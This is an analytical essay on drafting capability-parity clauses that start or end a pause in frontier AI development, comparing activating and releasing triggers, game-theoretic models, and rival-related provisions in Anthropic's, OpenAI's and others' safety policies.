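# Defining capability-parity triggers for a pause in frontier AI development

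## What a capability-parity trigger is and what its wording must settle

A capability-parity trigger is a clause in a treaty, statute or company policy that changes a party's duty to pause AI development when a rival's measured capability comes within a stated distance of the leader's. The rival may be another company or another country. Depending on the wording, the clause either starts a pause or ends one when the rival comes within that distance.

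Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, similarly defines it as the greater of the two firms' capabilities. A drafter also has to specify whether unreleased models count, since outsiders may never have seen a developer's best model.

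A pause is a temporary halt to work that would raise a developer's capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pausing firm keeps its capability, can resume at any time, and continues to expose everyone to whatever risk its existing systems carry. Proposals differ on how much the halt covers. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) called for a stop to training any system more powerful than OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks a workable regime should also leave room for safety research and include a procedure for approving the next step of development.

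PauseAI's halt would apply regardless of what rivals or models could do. An if-then commitment, by contrast, imposes a stated duty if a stated condition holds. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, works through one example. If a model can advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy it only where users reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those terms has to wait. A parity trigger replaces this condition on a single model's capabilities with a comparison between two parties, so a company's duty can change overnight even if its own models have not changed.

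Such comparisons matter more now than when most people could name the leader and assume it was far ahead. Euronews, in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), described Chinese frontier models as performing almost on par with American ones. In the same week, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and that no company felt able to slow down alone. A company that will not stop alone has to specify which rivals must stop with it, or how far behind they must be.

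### One gap, two opposite duties

An activating trigger starts a pause once the rival has caught up or nearly caught up with the leader. A releasing trigger ends a pause once the leader no longer has a sufficient lead. Both depend on the capability gap between leader and rival.

Suppose the leader scores 100 on an invented scale, the rival scores 90, and a gap of 5 points or less counts as parity. At full speed, the leader gains 2 points a month and the rival gains 3.

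Under an activating trigger, neither the leader nor the rival has to stop at first, because the gap is 10 points. Both continue, and the gap shrinks by a point a month. After five months the leader is at 110 and the rival at 105, so the trigger fires and both must stop.

Under a releasing trigger, the leader must stop immediately at 100 because it is far enough ahead. The rival, which the clause does not bind, keeps gaining 3 points a month and reaches 95 in about seven weeks. The leader's duty to stop then lapses, and it may resume.

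| Measured gap | Activating trigger | Releasing trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Neither party has to pause (100 and 90) | The leader must pause (100 and 90) |
| 6 points | Neither party has to pause yet (108 and 102) | The leader must still pause (100 and 94) |
| 5 points | Both parties must pause (110 and 105) | The leader may resume (100 and 95) |

A drafter who confuses the two gets the reverse of the intended rule in every row. The leader may continue while its lead is large enough for it to pause, or must pause just when that lead has run out. Loose phrases such as "a pause conditional on parity" invite this mistake because they could mean either, and even a perfect measurement of the gap would not settle which meaning was intended.

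The two can also be combined, with the leader stopping first and the rival joining it at parity. Fudenberg and Koh study such a strategy, which they call pacing. The follower develops at full speed, while the leader stops at some point and waits. Once they are level, both hold back until safety research has caught up. On the invented scale, the leader would wait at 100 and both would stop when the rival reached 95, 10 points lower than under the plain activating trigger. Parity then extends the pause to the rival instead of ending it for the leader. The leader loses half its lead by waiting.

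### Reasons to start a pause at parity

The case for an activating trigger rests on the drawbacks of an immediate freeze for both sides. If everyone stops today, the rival stays at 90, behind the leader, for as long as the freeze lasts, which gives it a reason to refuse or cheat. The leader risks losing its position. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objects that a freeze asks each party to give up advantage now on faith that its rivals are doing the same. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, warns that developers can conceal training runs far more easily than states can conceal missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

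Carlsmith points to a problem that arises even if nobody cheats. Suppose an international body has to approve each further step of development. It may need to see the leader's methods to judge whether a step is safe, and if some of its staff answer to the rival's government, the leader has to assume that those methods will leak. The regime would then erase the leader's advantage in algorithms, although it was only supposed to hold everyone in place. These objections mostly fall away at parity, because the rival would no longer be agreeing to stay behind and the leader would have little advantage left to lose.

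Some laboratory evidence suggests that position matters in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race game in which unsafe moves added to a risk of loss. Their unsafe choices were more closely related to the history of play and their competitive position than to the size of the risk or their own willingness to take risks, and fear of falling behind was among the causes identified in the study. I would not rely on this heavily, because governments and boards of directors may behave differently from people playing a game. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that a freeze that leaves one side behind also gives that side a motive to cut corners.

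An activating trigger that binds both sides at the same moment could also let them switch from rushing to holding back together. Carlsmith illustrates the advantage with invented odds. Say the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other side is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. If it is going to hold back, you may well do better by holding back, because rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so the situation is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. Carlsmith adds that real governments may hold false beliefs about the risk, or want different things, and that a government that sees no danger will rush regardless.

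The main objection is that waiting for parity means pausing later, at a higher capability and probably with more parties. In the example, the pause begins at 110 when it could have begun at 100. Fudenberg and Koh show how that extra capability can remove firms' incentive to pause. Let *D* be the distance between the capability frontier and the level that safety research can handle, and *g* the speed at which safety advances. Firms that stop at distance *D* must wait *D*/*g* for safety to catch up. While they wait, they forgo growth, and the danger from existing models continues. So there is a cutoff distance beyond which even two firms with equal capability do better by continuing to race than by waiting. If an activating trigger let the parties pass that cutoff before reaching parity, it would detect parity correctly, but neither party would still want to pause.

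Delay also gives more developers time to enter the race, and the pause would need the consent of each one. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, quotes the economist Dziuda, in whose model the race becomes riskier as the number of firms grows. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has kept its advantage in computing power. On that view, an American government that waits for parity gives up its bargaining position. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't affect whether the argument about leverage is sound.

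### Reasons to end a pause at parity

A releasing trigger suits a leader that wants to use its advantage for safety. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A developer that is ahead slows down on its own, spends the time on safety work, and ends the slowdown when it would otherwise fall behind. This is practical because nobody else has to agree. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a similar "escape clause" for early voluntary commitments, which lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. Anthropic's policy, as revised in February 2026, provides for delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

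A unilateral pause ends at parity because it protects nobody once someone less careful has taken the lead. Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads.

A lead gives a developer only as much time to pause as a rival needs to catch up. Carlsmith calculates this time from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The halving could slow during a pause, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. A rival with nearly equal resources would need far less time, and the leader in the example above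 would have seven weeks.

One drawback of the releasing trigger is that it restarts the race when the racers are closest together. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a risky technology. It finds that if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. If that is right, the leader's duty would lapse at about the moment the laggard stopped holding back. The result also matters for an activating trigger, because one that fired late would do so after the laggard had gained its reason to take the risk.

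Fudenberg and Koh quantify the same problem. In one of their worked cases, the leader is exactly at the safe level, 0.20 on their scale, and the rival is at 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of safety progress until the rival draws level, and then races. If the rival races throughout, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. If the rival joins the slowdown once the two are level, the same initial slowdown leads to lasting safety.

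The answer depends on how dangerous racing is. The model measures this danger as the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safe level the same value it has under the model's actual risks. In the worked case this rate is 0.9. Below a lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting joint restraint cannot hold. Above an upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which the rival's progress lowers it. With the paper's values (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the worked case lies between them, where either restraint or racing can sustain itself. In that range, a profit-seeking leader would voluntarily adopt a bare releasing trigger only if it cared about harm beyond its own losses or expected the rival to stop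 at parity too. The model's numbers are illustrations, since it has only two firms and a fixed rate of safety progress.

### What the wording must settle

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A commentary from NUS, the National University of Singapore, replied that the company had then answered none of those questions, and that without exit criteria a pause is only a deferral. A parity trigger needs a longer list, because it rests on facts about someone other than the party it binds. The sections that follow take up these choices, starting with the wording already present in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Charter. A clause has to settle eight things:

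1. Who the clause binds. A releasing trigger can bind the leader alone. An activating trigger that binds only the leader would stop it at parity and let the rival go past.
2. Which rivals count: any developer anywhere, named companies, or a country's best developer. A broad definition makes parity arrive sooner, which brings an activating trigger forward and cuts a releasing one short.
3. What the parties measure. The candidates are benchmark scores, the length of task a model can complete, the computing power used in training, and expert judgment.
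4. What value triggers the change, and whether it is a fixed level, a gap or a time lag. The Carnegie Endowment primer advises a buffer for ordinary if-then commitments, so that the duty begins when tests suggest a capability is near and does not wait until it is plainly present.
5. What evidence the parties may use, above all about unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In their middle range of risk, joint restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough.
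6. Who decides that the condition holds. If the leader does, it judges its own release from the duty.
7. By when they must decide. A ruling that takes three months would come too late for a lead worth seven weeks.
8. What duty follows. The clause has to say whether parity starts the pause or ends it, which work has to stop (training, internal use, release), and, if parity starts the pause, what later ends it.

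## How existing commitments refer to a rival's capability

Several AI companies have published promises that depend on what a rival can do. A drafter can read each as an early attempt at a trigger and ask who decides that the condition holds, on what evidence, and at what value, though none of them settles all eight of the choices listed above. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is the best place to start because it ties a delay in development directly to the company's lead.

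### Three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its Appendix A describes three situations involving competitors and attaches a duty to each.

In the first, Anthropic is ahead. It has built, or will imminently build, a "highly capable" model, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then requires itself to have a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, and promises to delay development and deployment until it has one. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a "significant lead". This is a releasing trigger, since a rival ends the delay by narrowing the gap.

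In the second situation, every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can. This clause works like an activating trigger because the rivals' arrival at the frontier helps create a duty to stop. However, it binds only Anthropic and applies only if all the relevant rivals can make such an argument.

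The third commitment depends on a competitor's safeguards, not its capability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay anything.

Neither of the first two scenarios covers the race that most people worry about, in which a careless developer is about to build a highly capable model. The first does not apply because a rival is close, and the second does not apply because not every rival is safe, so the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay. The company thinks pausing alone would mostly help the least cautious developers, and it also fears losing its ability to do safety research. The appendix therefore requires delay mainly when Anthropic could delay without losing its position.

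Most of the words that decide these cases have no numerical definition, so the same facts can lead to pauses of different lengths or to no pause at all. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and its nearest rival would need eight months to build one. If "soon" means within a year, the rival is already too close and Anthropic has no duty to delay. If "soon" means within six months, Anthropic would have to delay until its lead shrank to the smallest that counts as "significant". That would take five months if the smallest significant lead is three months, and two months if it is six.

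The five-month case is also ambiguous. After two months, the rival is only six months away from such a model, so it will "soon" have one and the first scenario no longer fits. Yet Anthropic still has a significant lead for another three months. The appendix uses one test for entering the scenario and another for ending the delay, and it is unclear what happens when they give different results. A drafter could avoid the problem by using the same measure for both, with a stated value for each.

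Doubt about the rival also favours continuing development. The duty begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is close, but it ends if Anthropic merely stops believing it has a lead. Such evidence is hard to get because a secretive developer anywhere could be close. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

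### The threshold for a "highly capable" model

"Highly capable" is the only term defined with a number. Section 3.6 of version 3.0 applies it to a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only AI research, where a model qualifies if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

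Readers soon found two meanings in that seemingly exact phrase. Anthropic (2026) explained in its online change log that the phrase could refer to doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or to doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 settled on the first meaning. The difference is large, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives an example of how to calculate a doubled rate of progress. In the example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls effective scaleup, is 3 × 3 = 9 times. These gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means a gain of about 81 times in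 one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

As of version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress as a whole has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to still greater acceleration.

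The July revision also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would continue at its old pace. The models would not cross the threshold by the second route, even though research would be going twice as fast as it would without them. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the old pace might simply continue. It admits that the threshold has been hard to apply in practice.

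Applying this definition to a rival is harder still. The first route refers to Anthropic's own models and staff. To decide whether a competitor will soon have such a model, someone has to choose whose researchers the model must be able to replace, and at what cost, and then assess whether it can, even though the competitor may not have released it. Anthropic has found this judgment difficult even for its own models. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, lower threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

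The table in Appendix A has the same wording in version 3.4 as in 3.0, but Anthropic changed its introduction to clarify that the company may pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This permits a pause in the careless-rival case but does not require one. The larger change was to the definition of "highly capable", which the appendix borrows from elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic revised that definition twice in five months, each time moving the point at which its duties begin without editing the clause that contains them. A treaty or contract that borrows a definition in this way should specify which version applies, or require the parties' consent to any change.

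### Who rules on the lead

Appendix A names no separate judge of whether the company has lost its lead, so the company decides this itself, even though it benefits when a delay ends. The appendix uses "we" throughout, and the rest of the policy shows who makes the decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final determination on risk assessments and any resulting plans for development or deployment. The officer also makes judgment calls on what the policy means.

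A second rule probably also covers a decision to resume because a rival has caught up. If the risk from AI across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' systems already create, it must publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must both explicitly approve the report. A decision to resume because a rival has caught up would usually rest on an argument of this kind, but the appendix does not state that the rule applies, so a cautious drafter would add that explicitly.

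Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request one. The reviewers comment on the quality of the reasoning but cannot rule that the lead still exists.

Another weakness is that Anthropic publishes these risk reports only every three to six months, so a seven-week lead, like the one in the earlier example, could vanish between two reports. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but that analysis concerns its own model and need not cover competitors.

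### Why Anthropic chose this design

Earlier versions of the policy instead treated a rival's progress as an exception to Anthropic's commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the United States government to act.

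If Anthropic knows nothing about its rivals, the new text imposes no duty to delay, whereas the old text kept its duty in place. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did not keep up, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

On the commercial side, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a longer case, which Williams and Freund report in part. He says the biggest change in the new policy is the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally. He thinks that sufficient regulation does not look likely, and that the highest standard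 of security against model theft is not currently possible. If he is right about security, an unconditional promise to wait for that standard would commit the company to a pause with no visible end.

Anthropic also argues that when crossing a threshold brings very costly safeguards or a halt, a company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it, which may give the public a misleading picture of the risk. This is a serious objection to any capability trigger, including the one in the new appendix. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, declaring a model highly capable still obliges it to delay. The company could avoid that duty by concluding that the model is less capable or, under the new appendix, that a rival is closer than it seemed.

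Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's policy rewrite and ended with a more favourable one. They see three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. Anthropic chose this last option, which they prefer. They doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. They also warn that a broken promise makes the next one harder to believe, that other companies may drop their promises without becoming more open, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

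The wording of the lead clause is a problem because outsiders do not know how large a lead has to be. Even if a company is entirely candid about its intentions, they cannot tell whether it has kept to them. It is still reasonable to prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that nobody will keep.

### Spending a lead in practice

Later in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in public than the appendix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, because the lead gives them "breathing room" to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he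 thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided the slowdown did not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Written as a clause, that would be a releasing condition in which the rival is a country. A leader that slows down uses up some of its lead, so one that wants to preserve the largest possible lead has a reason not to slow down. Amodei proposes holding the rival back, for example through restrictions on advanced chips, to give the leader more time. Whether this works depends on how long the lead is. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the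 time to seek an agreement with China. If that failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

Even this fallback includes a parity test, because someone has to judge how much development can slow down and still be fast enough. Lifland and Amodei therefore need the same measurement, but they disagree about how much time it would show and whether to negotiate before using that time.

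In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel, Amodei called a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this was a consistent policy, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. He also disputes Amodei's argument that a leader can pull the industry more strongly towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could do this from second place, and that its pursuit of the lead encourages others to race. His objection is also relevant to the appendix, because a company that thinks its own leadership makes everyone safer will be slow to conclude that it has a lead to spare.

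Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can delay without a parity clause. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on later ones. Amodei described the training delay as voluntary, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. As Reuters describes it, when the delay ends depends on Anthropic's own safety work, not on any rival's position. That makes the commitment easier to check from inside the company, but outsiders cannot infer from it how far Anthropic would let rivals gain on it.

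### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical condition.

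This clause is closest to an activating trigger, because another developer's progress starts OpenAI's duty to stop. It also requires more than a pause, since OpenAI would have to help the other project. Unlike Anthropic's lead clause, it includes both a probability and a period. But the probability is a forecast, and the clause doesn't specify who makes it. If one group of experts puts the chance at 45 percent and another at 55, OpenAI would continue under the first estimate and stop under the second, even if both groups agree about what the rival's current models can do. OpenAI could also accept the higher estimate but argue that the rival is not value-aligned. The condition is only an example of what an agreement might contain, so even a 90 percent chance would not by itself bind the company. The wording is from 2018, so anyone relying on it should check OpenAI's current text.

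OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, refers to rivals in the opposite spirit. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's. The clause loosens safeguards and does not mention a pause, but a pause trigger could usefully borrow its reliance on public release, which everyone can see, instead of depending on a guess about what a rival is about to develop. Such a trigger could come late, because a rival may have used the system internally for months before releasing it.

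Google DeepMind and Meta have weaker provisions about rivals. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In its own 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a danger that other companies' models already create may not count against a new one. Neither framework specifies a capability gap between the leading developer and a rival.

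### Pausing on danger alone

If rivals' capability is too hard to measure, a pause condition can leave it out. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, regardless of how advanced its rivals are, and notifies the other developers, which pause related work too. The developers analyse the danger and put precautions in place, and resume only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

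Suppose that models become dangerous at 100 on the previous section's invented scale. If the leader reaches 100 and fails the test while its rival is at 90, both must stop. This doesn't require anyone to measure the ten-point gap, and the pause begins earlier than under the activating trigger, which would not have applied until the leader was at 110. But the rival has to stop while it is behind, so the objection to an immediate freeze also applies here. A parity condition would weaken that objection, but the two sides would have to agree on how to measure each other.

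| Text | Direction | Measure and value | Who decides | Undefined terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Appendix A, Anthropic in the lead | Releasing: the delay ends when the lead does | The "highly capable" threshold; no value for the lead | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Imminently, soon, clear evidence, significant lead |
| Anthropic, Appendix A, competitors with strong safety measures | Activating, for Anthropic alone | The same threshold for rivals, plus an estimate of their safety | The same two officers | Soon, strong evidence, strong arguments |
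| Anthropic, exception in the second version of its policy | Loosens safeguards | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Imminently, equivalent |
| OpenAI, Charter of 2018 | Activating, for OpenAI alone, with a duty to assist | Chance of building AGI; above 50 percent within two years, as an example | Nobody named | Close, value-aligned, safety-conscious |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of 2025 | Loosens safeguards | A rival's release of a high-risk system | OpenAI | Comparable safeguards, meaningfully |
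| Alaga and Schuett, coordinated pausing | Starts a pause for all, with no parity condition | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Whoever runs the agreed tests | Related work, adequate precautions |

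## Choosing the rivals and the form of the comparison

A drafter who keeps a parity condition must decide whose capability counts and how to express the gap between the two sides. Either choice can make the trigger fire months earlier or later, even if everyone agrees on the test results.

### Which rivals count

The narrowest option is a list of named companies. Its membership is clear, and every company on it can sign. But the strongest rival keeps changing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model. By May 2026, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters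 anyone can download) at that point. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it on cyber tests, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A clause written in May that named only DeepSeek would have tracked the wrong company by the end of June. A list also has to cover successors and new names, since companies can rename themselves, as Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did.

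A broader clause counts the best model from any developer in a given country. It still works if a different company takes the lead, and it suits a treaty or statute because a government can take responsibility for all its companies. It doesn't suit a promise by a single company, because if Anthropic paused and counted only Chinese rivals, OpenAI could overtake it without ending the pause. Drafters also have to specify whether a developer's country depends on its headquarters, its owners or the location of its computers.

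The third option is to count any open-weight model. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some are American, and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's own service. Open weights make testing easier, since CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without Z.ai's help. They also make release irreversible. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Once an open-weight model matches the leader, the leader's pause no longer keeps that capability out of anyone's hands, which is a good reason to count such models in a releasing trigger. An activating trigger must bind the developer, because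 it needs someone who can stop, and nobody controls all the copies of a downloaded model.

The right group therefore depends on whether the trigger activates or releases the pause. An activating trigger should cover the parties that would have to stop, while a releasing trigger should cover anyone who could defeat the purpose of the pause by overtaking the leader, whether or not they have signed anything.

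This distinction matters when a new developer appears. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that few people had heard of DeepSeek when it released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones. If a clause counts "any developer", such a newcomer counts from the day it qualifies. Under a releasing trigger, that could free the leader before anyone has checked the newcomer's results, so the clause should allow a short period for confirmation. Under an activating trigger, the existing parties would have to stop while the newcomer, which had agreed to nothing, carried on. The drafter can make the existing parties' duty to stop conditional on the newcomer joining, or have the newcomer's government bind it in advance. A clause can combine a fixed list of bound parties with an open category of counted rivals.

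### Whether unreleased models count

Outsiders usually see when a company released a model, but not when it finished building it. If the leader holds its models back for *a* months before release and the rival holds its own back for *b* months, the true lag is the lag between releases plus *a* minus *b*. For example, if matching models come out four months apart, and the leader waits three months and the rival one, the true lag is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If the leader waits one month and the rival three, the true lag is two months.

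Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the lead of closed models because the leading companies do not always release their best work. Counting unreleased models would fix this problem if testers had access to both sides' models. Comparing the leader's unreleased models with the rival's public ones would exaggerate the lead, so a clause should treat both sides alike.

Early access can also limit testing. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. Their overall cyber score for it is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than their scores for other models. They could conclude that the model was well below the frontier, but they did not estimate how many months behind it was.

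### Level, gap and time lag

A level trigger fires when the rival's score reaches a fixed value. A gap trigger fires when the leader's margin over the rival falls to a stated number of points. A time-lag trigger fires when the leader first reached the rival's present score no more than a stated number of months ago. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag for each new open model as the model's release date minus the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high.

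If the frontier rises steadily by *r* points a year, a gap of *g* points equals a time lag of about 12*g*/*r* months. Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores rose from 142 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals 12 × 5/15 = 4 months. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same gap would equal two months, so a trigger set in points at today's pace would leave half the time its drafters intended. A trigger set in months would avoid this problem because the equivalent number of points would increase with the pace of progress.

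The conversion assumes smooth progress, but the frontier often jumps. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model scored 60. A clause that treated any lag under four months as parity would have fired even though the rival was nine points behind.

A level trigger is met when a rival reaches a fixed score, regardless of the leader's score. If the level is *h* points above the rival's current score and the rival gains *r* points a year, the rival reaches it in *h*/*r* years. A rival that is 10 points below the level and gains 15 points a year would reach it in eight months. This form avoids arguments about the leader's unreleased models, but the drafter has to choose a level that will still be meaningful when the rival reaches it. The leader may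 be far ahead by then, so meeting the trigger would show that the rival had become capable but not that it had caught up.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, offers both forms of a related rule that limits which models a company may use to automate AI research. The lag version allows only models that finished training at least nine months ago, so the limit rises automatically. The level version, which the authors consider more complicated, allows only models below a set ECI score. They add that one country acting alone could feasibly hold that score constant only if it were fairly high.

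The forms of comparison differ most when the leader pauses. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the rival is at 95, and both have been gaining 15 points a year. The time lag is then four months.

| Trigger | If both continue | If the leader pauses at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Level: the rival reaches 97.5 | Fires after 2 months | Fires after 2 months |
| Gap: 2.5 points or less | Never fires | Fires after 2 months |
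| Time lag: 2 months or less | Never fires | Does not fire before the rival draws level, after 4 months |

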